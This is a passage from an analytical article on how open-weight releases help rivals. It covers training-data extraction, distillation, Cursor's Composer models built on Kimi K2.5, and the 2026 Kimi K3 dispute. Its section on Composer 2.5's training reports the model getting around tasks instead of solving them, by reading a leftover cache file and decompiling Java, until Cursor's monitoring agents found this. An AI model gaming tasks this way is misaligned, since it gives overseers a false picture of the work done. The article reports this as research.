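Barbero's team found that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to reproduce its training questions, even though the method doesn't train it to generate them. They tested the 7-billion-weight version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reproduction of R1's method whose training problems are public. The model reproduced some of the problems word for word, including a long polynomial division, and then solved them. It assigned many of the training questions a higher probability than its base model, Qwen2.5, did. For some, the probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The team could not explain the increase.

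They then ran an experiment similar to the OLMo one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 of the public problems and had the resulting model generate 100,000 problems. Gemini 2.5 removed those that were invalid, incomplete or wrong, and they picked 57,000 of the rest at random. A fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on these, did about as well as the first model on four mathematics tests.

This is weaker evidence than the OLMo result. Qwen2.5-7B had already memorised part of MATH-500, one of the four tests, and other researchers have raised its mathematics scores with random rewards. If almost any training raises its score, a similar score does not show that the extracted problems were as good as the originals.

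### How much a rival could gain from extraction

The experiments used models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Nobody knows whether a model the size of Kimi K3 reveals more or less of its post-training data. Larger models can memorise more, but their developers also have more post-training data to protect.

A rival would also need a base model. Barbero's team used the OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 base models, so they skipped pretraining, the most expensive stage. They did not try to reconstruct the pretraining corpus, which for OLMo 2 fills 22.4 terabytes. The chat markers would be poorly suited to that because they steer the model towards post-training data.

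For newer models, even recovering every question might not be enough. A model such as Kimi K2 might repeat the wording of a tool-use task from its training, but a rival would still have to build the environment and the program that scores the result. Mathematics problems are much easier to reuse because the answer is a number.

Within these limits, this is the clearest case so far of released weights revealing part of a training recipe. Ai2 put a lot of work into collecting its 939,000 examples, and Barbero's team obtained a partial substitute by running the model. Training on the substitute produced a model roughly as good as the original but worse at following instructions, so a company that wanted to build a successor would still have to improve on the extracted data.

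### How close fully open models come to the others

Fully open models now score close to open-weight models of the same size. The table compares the updated Olmo 3 with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, using scores from Ettinger's team.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
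| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo is ahead in mathematics and well ahead in following instructions, but trails by seven to ten points in programming, logic and science. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A more recent comparison is Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model that Marin released in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts it at about the level of gpt-oss, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

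The largest models differ much more in computation. The estimates below assume six operations per active weight per token, except for Llama 3.1, where Meta published the total.

| Model | Release | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | Fully open | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
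| Kimi K2 | Open-weight | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin finished pretraining its 535-billion-weight model on 5 November 2026. The run came nearly two years after DeepSeek-V3's. It used about three-quarters as much computation as that run and a fifteenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B's.

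### What a full release leaves out

Marin publishes its reasoning as well as its results. Dial's account of the 535-billion-weight model gives the evidence behind each part of the architecture and a rule for the learning rate η:

η = 0.087571 · D^−0.3461 · h^−0.3448 · √B

Here D is the number of training tokens, h the number of values that represent each token, and B the number of tokens per batch. For Marin's run, which used 18 trillion tokens, 6,144 values per token and batches of 46.1 million tokens, the rule gives about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴. A rival could not have learned this rule from the weights. But Marin fitted it to its own design and optimizers, so a company with a different design would have to run its own experiments.

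The engineering is harder to hand over. A model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 535 billion weights take up nearly 8 tebibytes, more than 40 times what one of Marin's processors can hold. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains how Marin spread the experts over many processors and sent each token to the processors holding its experts. The team tried existing software before writing its own, which gives each expert room for a fixed number of tokens and drops any extras. It dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments, and the processors reached 21.5% of their theoretical speed.

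Ettinger's team reached about 41% with Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model. The gap suggests how much can depend on software, though it does not measure the two teams' skill, because that model has no experts and ran on different processors. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports an earlier Marin test in which a new design with experts should have been 6.7 times as efficient as the old dense one, but was only 3.6 times as efficient on the processors available. DeepSeek had explained its solution to this problem for Nvidia's H800 in 2024, but Marin used different hardware and software, so it had to redo much of the work.

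Some lessons are missing even from public datasets. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a first-person account of the post-training, reports that removing programs that failed their tests from the training data often made a reasoning model worse, because varied reasoning mattered more than correct answers. Someone looking only at the dataset might think the faulty programs were left in through carelessness. The account recommends judging data by experiments rather than by how good it looks.

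The judgement a team uses during a training run is even harder to write down. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the Marin team started with a solid recipe, measured the run closely and changed course when necessary. Public logs record what the team changed and when. The next run will have different problems, and its team will have to decide which ones to act on.

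### Know-how, money, compute and data rights

Data rights constrain fully open developers more than closed developers, who can partly avoid them. Marin accepts only datasets with permissive licences or explicit permission for training. It also leaves the data with its original publishers, so anything they remove also disappears from Marin's corpus. One large code dataset regularly loses files as programmers opt out, and Held acknowledges that nobody can then reproduce the dataset exactly.

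Even under these rules, Marin has 25 trillion tokens, which is within the 15 to 40 trillion that Held gives for recent open-weight models. The rules may have lowered the quality of its text, since some of the best books and articles are not available under such terms, but no one has measured the effect.

Good data for reinforcement learning is scarcer. Feuer writes that very little of it is public and that open software for this stage is less mature than what frontier companies use. Other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams. Because money can buy both data and people who already have the know-how, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

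Access to compute also depends largely on money. Marin's largest run relied on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Ai2 has more secure funding. Its *NSF OMAI* reports a combined award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. The award is 55 times the price of Olmo 3's final training run, but it must also cover staff, failed experiments and equipment. Meta planned to spend more than 450 times the amount of the award in 2025 alone.

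For pretraining at moderate size, missing know-how seems to explain little of the gap. Ai2 came close to Qwen3 32B without Alibaba's recipe, and Google repeated Ai2's pretraining on different hardware. Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year and still trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Its staff solved hard engineering problems within months, with the help of public papers, data and code.

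Know-how probably matters more in post-training, where it is closely tied to private data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 fixed far more of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified than DeepSeek's V3 did, even though Moonshot used slightly less computation to pretrain it. Moonshot had changed the optimizer, the training text and the post-training, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

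Marin's 535-billion-parameter model could help separate these causes, because its pretraining compute is close to K2's and its data and methods are public. If it falls well short of K2 after post-training, pretraining compute will explain only a small part of the gap.

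## Meta and Cursor: using released models as teachers and starting points

Ai2 and Marin train their models from random weights. A company can avoid much of that work by using another developer's finished model, either as a teacher whose outputs it trains on or as a starting point whose weights it trains further. Meta reportedly used open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train Muse Spark, a closed model it released in April 2026. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Less than four months later, Cursor released a larger model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business.

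### How distillation works

The simplest kind of distillation uses only text. The teacher answers many questions, and the student trains on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss, as if people had written them. DeepSeek made its distilled versions of R1 this way.

A student can learn more from each position in a text if it sees the teacher's full probabilities. Let q(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to v as the next token, and p(v) the student's probability. The loss at that position, summed over every token v in the vocabulary, is

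L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

Suppose the text so far is "The ship sailed into the" and the vocabulary has only four words. Training raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push if the teacher writes "harbour" | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
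| bay | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| storm | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| night | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.35 |

If the student is trained only on the word "harbour", training treats it as the one right answer. This lowers the scores for "bay" and "storm", although the teacher gives both a higher probability than the student does. Over many samples these errors cancel out, because the teacher also produces "bay" a fifth of the time, and the average change in scores equals the one in the last column. But long texts rarely repeat a context, so the student normally gets one sample per position. Training on the teacher's full probabilities gives the average change immediately.

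The loss from the full probabilities is 1.40 in this example. It would fall to 1.06 if the student matched the teacher exactly, and it can't go lower because the teacher spreads its probability over more than one possible next word. The difference, 0.34, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Students that train only on the teacher's text also aren't trained to continue their own text, including their mistakes, as they must in use. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it writes itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each position. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models widely use distillation in post-training, including on-policy distillation and self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version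 of itself.

### What weights allow that a paid interface does not

A paid API usually returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. That is enough to train a student model on the teacher's output. A company with the weights can also get the probability of every possible token at every position, including in text the teacher did not write, which on-policy distillation requires.

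The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers, before choosing a base model, measured how well the candidates predicted the company's private code. It gives results for three open-weight models. The same table includes five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but has no results for them on this test, which would have required them to return probabilities for code that Cursor supplied.

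Full probabilities are harder to use when the two models have different tokenizers, because the loss formula compares p and q for the same token. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and that of the larger K2-Horizon models has 250,624, so the two can't match. Suppose the teacher splits "harbour" into "har" and "bour" and gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.97. A student with a single token for "harbour" could use the product, about 0.60. But the teacher has to do an extra calculation for every candidate word that it splits, and in some places the two models' token boundaries don't line up.

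Training on text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can re-tokenize the text. Cursor's comparison also avoided it by summing the loss over the same code instead of averaging it per token, which makes the totals comparable even if one model splits the code into more tokens than another.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula that predicts a student model's performance from the total computing budget and how it is split between student and teacher. If a teacher already exists, or will teach many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of computation that grows predictably with the student's size. If a company wants only one student and would have to train the teacher too, ordinary pretraining works better.

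An open-weight release lets rivals use a teacher model without training one. Moonshot used about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain Kimi K2, and a company that downloads the model only has to run it, though that still takes a significant amount of compute. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight per token, and training takes roughly six. To teach a student with 8 billion weights, Kimi K2 would use about 65 billion operations per token to calculate its probabilities, and the student would use about 48 billion to learn from them. With the same compute, the distilled student could therefore train on less than half as many tokens as a student trained without a teacher. A company can reduce the teacher's compute per student by storing its outputs and using them for several students.

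The upper limit matters more for a company with a very large budget. A student model of fixed size, trained for long enough, does at least as well with ordinary pretraining as with distillation, so using another company's model as the teacher saves less. Meta had such a budget when it trained its next model after Llama 4.

### Avocado's reported teachers

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Meta might keep Avocado, the model later named Muse Spark, closed. CNBC also reported this possibility. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, Bloomberg also reported that Meta was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train Avocado.

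Some retellings changed the claim. Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, list "OpenAI's proprietary systems" in place of gpt-oss. Using those systems would be a different practice, because Meta can download gpt-oss and run it on its own processors but can reach OpenAI's closed models only through OpenAI's service. Gao and Chen also say it was unclear which Qwen model Meta had used.

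A developer can use another model in training without copying its probabilities, by having it write questions and answers, rewrite documents, judge which web pages are worth keeping, or grade a student model's attempts. Meta's Llama Team had already used Llama 2 to judge pages for Llama 3. Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen have different tokenizers, so learning from the full probabilities of all three would have been awkward. Meta more likely used them to write or judge text, but its staff haven't described this, and I am inferring it from how distillation works.

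Generating text with such models takes little compute. gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active weights, so it needs about 10²² operations to write a trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 3,700 times as many to pretrain. Generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does, which narrows the gap, but the compute needed would still be small for Meta.

The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* describes a memo by Megan Fu, a product manager, on Avocado's results after pretraining. Fu wrote that Avocado outperformed the best freely available base models and could compete with leading post-trained models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual tasks. She also wrote that it used computing power ten times as efficiently as Llama 4 Maverick and a hundred times as efficiently as Behemoth, which she attributed to better training data, improvements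 to the technical foundation and changes to the training method.

Borrowed models could have helped with the first of these, because Meta could use them to write or select data, but they would have helped much less with the other two. Meta had trained three generations of Llama before Llama 4, so it did not need Gemma or Qwen to learn how to pretrain a model. If Bloomberg's report is right, Meta seems to have used the three models more to get training data easily than to learn how to build a successor.

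But data is an important part of a training recipe, and Behemoth's problems had included cleaning new web text. A cheap source of good text or judgements could have helped substantially, though outsiders can't measure how much it did. Because Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, researchers can't search its weights for traces of the three teachers, as others searched gpt-oss's weights for traces of its training data.

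### Why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

Cursor had a commercial reason to stop depending on other companies' models. It sold access to Anthropic's models while competing with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026) reports that Cursor's executives were already worried because Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another coding company, during Windsurf's acquisition talks with OpenAI. On 5 January 2026, Truell told staff at an emergency meeting that Cursor needed to build its own model.

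Cursor released its first Composer model in late 2025. For Composer 2, the company compared several open-weight models as possible bases. The technical report gives results for three, all from Chinese companies.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 83.2% | 79.2% | 68.9% |
| Errors in tracking edits to a file (lower is better) | 86 | 92 | 66 |
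| Total loss on Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 13.81 million | 14.11 million | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its strong general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. Cursor left out tests of coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that a base model's score is a poor guide to the final model's. A rival choosing a base model therefore needs its own tests, and Cursor made one from questions that earlier Composer models had needed to look up.

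The investor Tunguz offers a broader explanation for American companies' use of Chinese models, which is that the Chinese models are newer. He calculated that leading American open models averaged eight months old and Chinese ones seven weeks. Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old when Cursor launched Composer 2. Cursor also used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a much smaller model, for experiments that it did not have the resources to run repeatedly at Kimi's size.

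Cursor did not make Kimi's role clear when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a developer found the name "kimi_k2_p5_rl" while inspecting the tool's configuration. Cursor's Lee Robinson then confirmed that the company had started from an open model and said Cursor would do full pretraining in future. Moonshot welcomed the news and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

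### Continued pretraining

Cursor first pretrained Kimi K2.5 further on a large data mixture, mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter part extended the length to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks followed. The loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily during training.

The researchers used Qwen3-Coder to test whether a lower loss on code leads to a better agent. They trained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. This result helped justify more continued pretraining before reinforcement learning.

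Cursor had to adapt its software to the architecture it inherited from Kimi. K2.5 uses latent attention, which Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek's design reached an American product through Moonshot's weights. To reduce communication when dividing long texts among processors, Cursor had the processors send each other the compressed vectors and rebuild the keys and values on arrival. It also worked with the company Colfax on faster code for attention with K2.5's dimensions, which the report calls the "DeepSeek shapes".

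The report also describes distillation with full probabilities. To make Composer 2 write faster, Cursor trained extra layers that draft several tokens for the main model to check. These layers learned to predict the main model's exact probabilities at each position. They used the same tokenizer as the main model, so Cursor did not have to match probabilities across different tokenizers, which is the usual difficulty.

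For Composer 2.5, Cursor trained the same Kimi checkpoint further, this time with the Muon optimizer. Cursor applied Muon separately to each attention head and each expert, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Zhipu had already described a per-head version in its GLM-5 paper, though Cursor may have arrived at the method independently. Cursor's engineers also had to spread the work over many processors, and they reduced each optimizer step to 0.2 seconds.

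### Reinforcement learning in a real product

The next stage of Composer 2's training depended heavily on Cursor's product and computing platform, neither of which came with Kimi's weights. Cursor trained the model on coding tasks with the same tools and structure that customers use. Its Anyrun platform can run hundreds of thousands of isolated computers in each cluster, each able to hold a complete programming environment.

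Cursor used a relative of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, but left out the division by the standard deviation. If four attempts at a task all succeed and a small style penalty lowers the fourth's reward from 1.00 to 0.99, the usual formula gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. It would give the same advantages if the fourth attempt had failed completely, whereas without the division the small penalty has only a small effect.

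The researchers also tested ignoring attempts that run past the length limit, the change that had added six points to DAPO's score. They saw no benefit in small experiments and did not adopt it. Composer 2 can summarise its own work when a task becomes long and continue from the summary, so it reaches the limit less often than a model that must write one continuous answer.

To keep the model from changing too fast during training, Cursor uses sampled text to estimate the KL divergence between the model and a reference model. Let r be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sample. Many open-source programs use the published estimate (r − 1) − log r, which varies little when the models are similar. But if r is 100, this estimate is about 94, while the simpler estimate −log r is −4.6. A few such samples can dominate the average, so Cursor used the simpler estimate.

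Cursor also penalised effort, so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly. If x measures effort, such as the number of tokens and tool calls, the penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set how sharply the curve bends. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The model therefore learns to save effort on short tasks and still keep working on long ones.

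Small numerical choices could ruin a training run. When Cursor used a fast approximation for division in one of its low-precision formats, training broke down after roughly a hundred steps, although the same kind of approximation caused no trouble in another format. Rivals can learn this from the report, but Cursor could not have learned it from Moonshot's weights.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes found ways around the work. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor used monitoring agents to find these workarounds.

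Composer 2.5 also learned by self-distillation. When the model made a particular mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint just before that point, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint acted as teacher to the model without it, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only. An ordinary reward at the end of a task with hundreds of tool calls would barely have reflected the mistake.

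### How much Cursor added

Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total computation to Cursor's own training and reinforcement learning. The remaining 15% covers Kimi K2 and K2.5. If Cursor counts computation in the usual way, that 15% must include the 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations of K2's pretraining, so Cursor's share would be at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

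The 15% share of computation that went into Kimi's weights understates their value to Cursor. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation but, as DeepSeek had found, needs a strong base model to start from. Without the base model that Moonshot had paid to train, Cursor could not have made good use of the remaining 85%.

The table compares the base model, Kimi K2.5, with both Composer models. Kimi K2.5 has two scores on the public tests because Cursor ran it in Cursor's own software and also listed Moonshot's results.

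| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's result | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | | 61.3 | |
| CursorBench 3.1, with harder tasks | | | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

Composer 2's biggest gain over Kimi K2.5, 25 points, is on Cursor's own test, CursorBench. Its tasks come from the company's engineers, who often give short and vague instructions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used versions of SWE-bench. The test is realistic for Cursor's customers, but Composer 2 had trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi K2.5 had not, so part of the gain probably reflects familiarity with those tools.

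On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats Kimi by either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi score one uses, and Cursor calls the two models similar in its report. Terminal-Bench gives better evidence of a general improvement in programming, because Composer 2 beats both Kimi scores by more than ten points. Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, gained another 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench, so Composer 2 had not reached the limit of what Cursor could get from Kimi's weights.

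Cursor focused on improving the model at coding, not at everything. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano compares a model to a storage drive that can hold a limited number of bits. The technical report attributes Composer 2's low running cost to this specialisation. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that Cursor needs a fast, cheap model for developers, not a generalist. A full successor to Kimi K2.5 would also have to match it outside programming, which these tests don't measure.

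### From Composer to Grok 4.5

Cursor next set out to train a model that did not start from Kimi. In April 2026 it formed a partnership with SpaceX, explaining that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". Alongside Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. If that means ten times as much as Composer 2.5, the earlier estimate implies at least 2 × 10²⁶ operations for the new model.

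In June, Truell said that the new model had 1.5 trillion weights and had been trained from scratch on more than 100,000 processors, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). Unlike Composer, it was a general model. The two companies released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as SpaceXAI's smartest model yet.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained the model jointly. Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data that record how developers and agents work with code and software tools. For reinforcement learning, Cursor's engineers specified problems and ways to check the answers, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environments. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It used its previous model to help with this work, so Kimi's weights may have contributed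 indirectly to Grok 4.5, even though the new model did not contain them.

In Musk's account, Cursor had a smaller part in the pretraining. In a post about a Grok base model that also had 1.5 trillion weights, Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training". If this was the base of Grok 4.5, as the size suggests, SpaceXAI may have done most of the pretraining before adding Cursor's data. The two accounts are compatible because a late training stage can be very large. The K2 Team, for instance, used 1.9 trillion tokens for mid-training.

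SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor (2026) again emphasised access to processors, describing SpaceX's fleet as the largest in the world. The later Grok 4.7 uses a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's, and Cursor says it too was jointly trained. Cursor has said it will keep releasing models of Composer 2.5's size.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

Mathematically, distillation seems unable to make a student better than its teacher. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training does not push the student past that point. The distilled Qwen2.5-32B fits this pattern, since it scored below its teacher, R1.

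The argument holds only if the teacher's outputs are the student's sole source of information. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 40% of its attempts. A student that copied it perfectly would also succeed 40% of the time. But if a program can check the answers, the developer can train the student on only the correct ones. DeepSeek did something close to this in R1's second round of fine-tuning, which raised its AIME score.

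Cursor's hints similarly give the teacher information that the student lacks. Here the developer had to know what the mistake was before writing the hint.

Composer 2 provides more disputed evidence, because Cursor used Kimi K2.5 as a starting point rather than a teacher. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to choose good solutions it could already find. To test this, Cursor measured both the average score and the share of tasks the model solved at least once in K attempts. If training only changed how often the model chose each solution, one might expect the second figure to stay flat. Both rose, which Cursor takes as a sign that its model could reach more correct solutions.

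This does not rule out the sceptics' explanation. If the base model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 1.6% chance of finding it in 16 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 97%, even though the base model could already find the solution. But the distinction matters little to a company that sells a programming tool, because a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is useless to most customers.

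Avocado may be another exception. If it did learn from Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen, and if Fu's memo is right that it beat the best freely available base models, it surpassed at least some of its teachers. But Meta also pretrained it on other data, so this is weak evidence about what distillation alone can do. To surpass a teacher, a student needs information that the teacher's ordinary outputs don't contain, such as test results, better data or corrections. A rival that has only the teacher's weights still has to supply that information itself.

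### Does adapting models teach a company to pretrain them?

Cursor's history best supports the idea. Its first Composer models relied on reinforcement learning, and version 1.5 used more than 20 times as much of it as the first. Composer 2 added continued pretraining, and Composer 2.5 added a new optimizer for that pretraining. Cursor then built a model from scratch. Each step required skills that pretraining also needs, such as dividing a trillion-weight model among processors, keeping low-precision arithmetic stable and recovering from hardware failures. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the team behind Kimi K2.5 and the makers of the open-source software that Cursor used.

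Working with Kimi also let Cursor learn about training data on a full-size model. Cursor found that lower loss on code leads to better agents, a finding that also applies to pretraining. A company with only paid access to closed models could not have run that experiment.

But starting from Kimi spared Cursor many of the decisions that a new pretraining run requires. Moonshot had already designed the tokenizer, chosen the number of layers and experts, and built a general corpus. It had also dealt with the unstable attention scores that Muon produced in K2. Cursor's researchers could work on code without finding out how much mathematics, history or Chinese text a model needs in its first ten trillion tokens.

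Cursor also did not build the new model alone. Its partner, SpaceXAI, had trained earlier Grok models and had a huge cluster of processors. Cursor said in its announcements that it had mainly lacked computing power, and it credited the new model to "our combined data and training techniques", not to what its team learned from Kimi. Adapting Kimi may have helped Cursor become a useful partner by giving it a successful product, a large supply of data and staff who could run reinforcement learning at scale, but that is a weaker claim than saying it taught Cursor to pretrain.

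Marin shows that a developer can reach DeepSeek-V3's scale without adapting a released model. It pretrained its own smaller models first and read what others had published. A company that moved from adapting another developer's base model to pretraining its own, without an experienced partner, would be a fairer test of adaptation. Cursor said in March that it intended to do full pretraining, but its partnership with SpaceX began the following month, before Cursor had shown whether it could do so alone.

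## Kimi K3: the 2026 dispute over open release and the lag between rivals

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eight days after Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter defending open weights, and officials in Washington had considered restricting them. The dispute was mostly about who may use such models. But K3's release is also relevant to whether weights help rivals build successors, because every developer could download the same very strong model on the same day.

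### From service to weights in eleven days

Moonshot AI first offered K3 only through its own apps and a paid interface, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In its launch post, the company conceded that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Until then, American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions.

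On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). MoonEP spreads the experts' work evenly over many processors, FlashKDA is fast code for K3's linear attention, and AgentENV supplies environments for training agents. Moonshot explained how it collected its training data but did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Withholding data is normal for open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable ones, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

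According to the technical report, Moonshot AI lengthened K3's context in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million. For post-training, it used reinforcement learning to produce nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general tasks, agents and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. Moonshot also created 51.2 million isolated environments for training and testing, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A rival can copy the nine-teacher plan after reading a paragraph about it, but would need far longer to write the tasks and run the environments.

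Moonshot also offers a reason why open models trail closed ones. As genaiassembling summarises it, open developers had made quick progress on reinforcement learning and long reasoning but had left their base models at around a trillion weights. Moonshot expected that further post-training of similar base models would make open models converge with one another while the best closed models pulled away. It responded with a bigger pretraining run, so on Moonshot's own account open models had lacked scale. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly described K3 as Moonshot scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments, whereas DeepSeek's R1 had been an unusually quick change of direction.

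A strong model can also help build its successor. According to the launch post, late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a processor. Any company that downloads K3 can give it the same work without knowing how Moonshot trained it. A model available only through a paid interface would be almost as useful for this, unless the provider's terms forbid using it to develop competitors.

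### The companies' letter

K3 prompted a group of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, to publish an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX also signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation.

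The signatories mainly argue that open weights are useful to the people who build with them. They write that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models "without training one from scratch", choose a cheaper model for simple tasks, and avoid depending on a single supplier. None of these benefits requires anyone to learn about pretraining from K3. The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, which they call a shared foundation of knowledge for later engineers. That argument is more relevant to building successor models, but the comparison is loose because K3's weights are more like a compiled program than its source code.

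The signatories' requests to government suggest they do not think weights are enough. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. A company that only wanted to run or lightly adapt K3 would need little of this. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models. By September, Mozilla had reported that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

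### Amodei's reply

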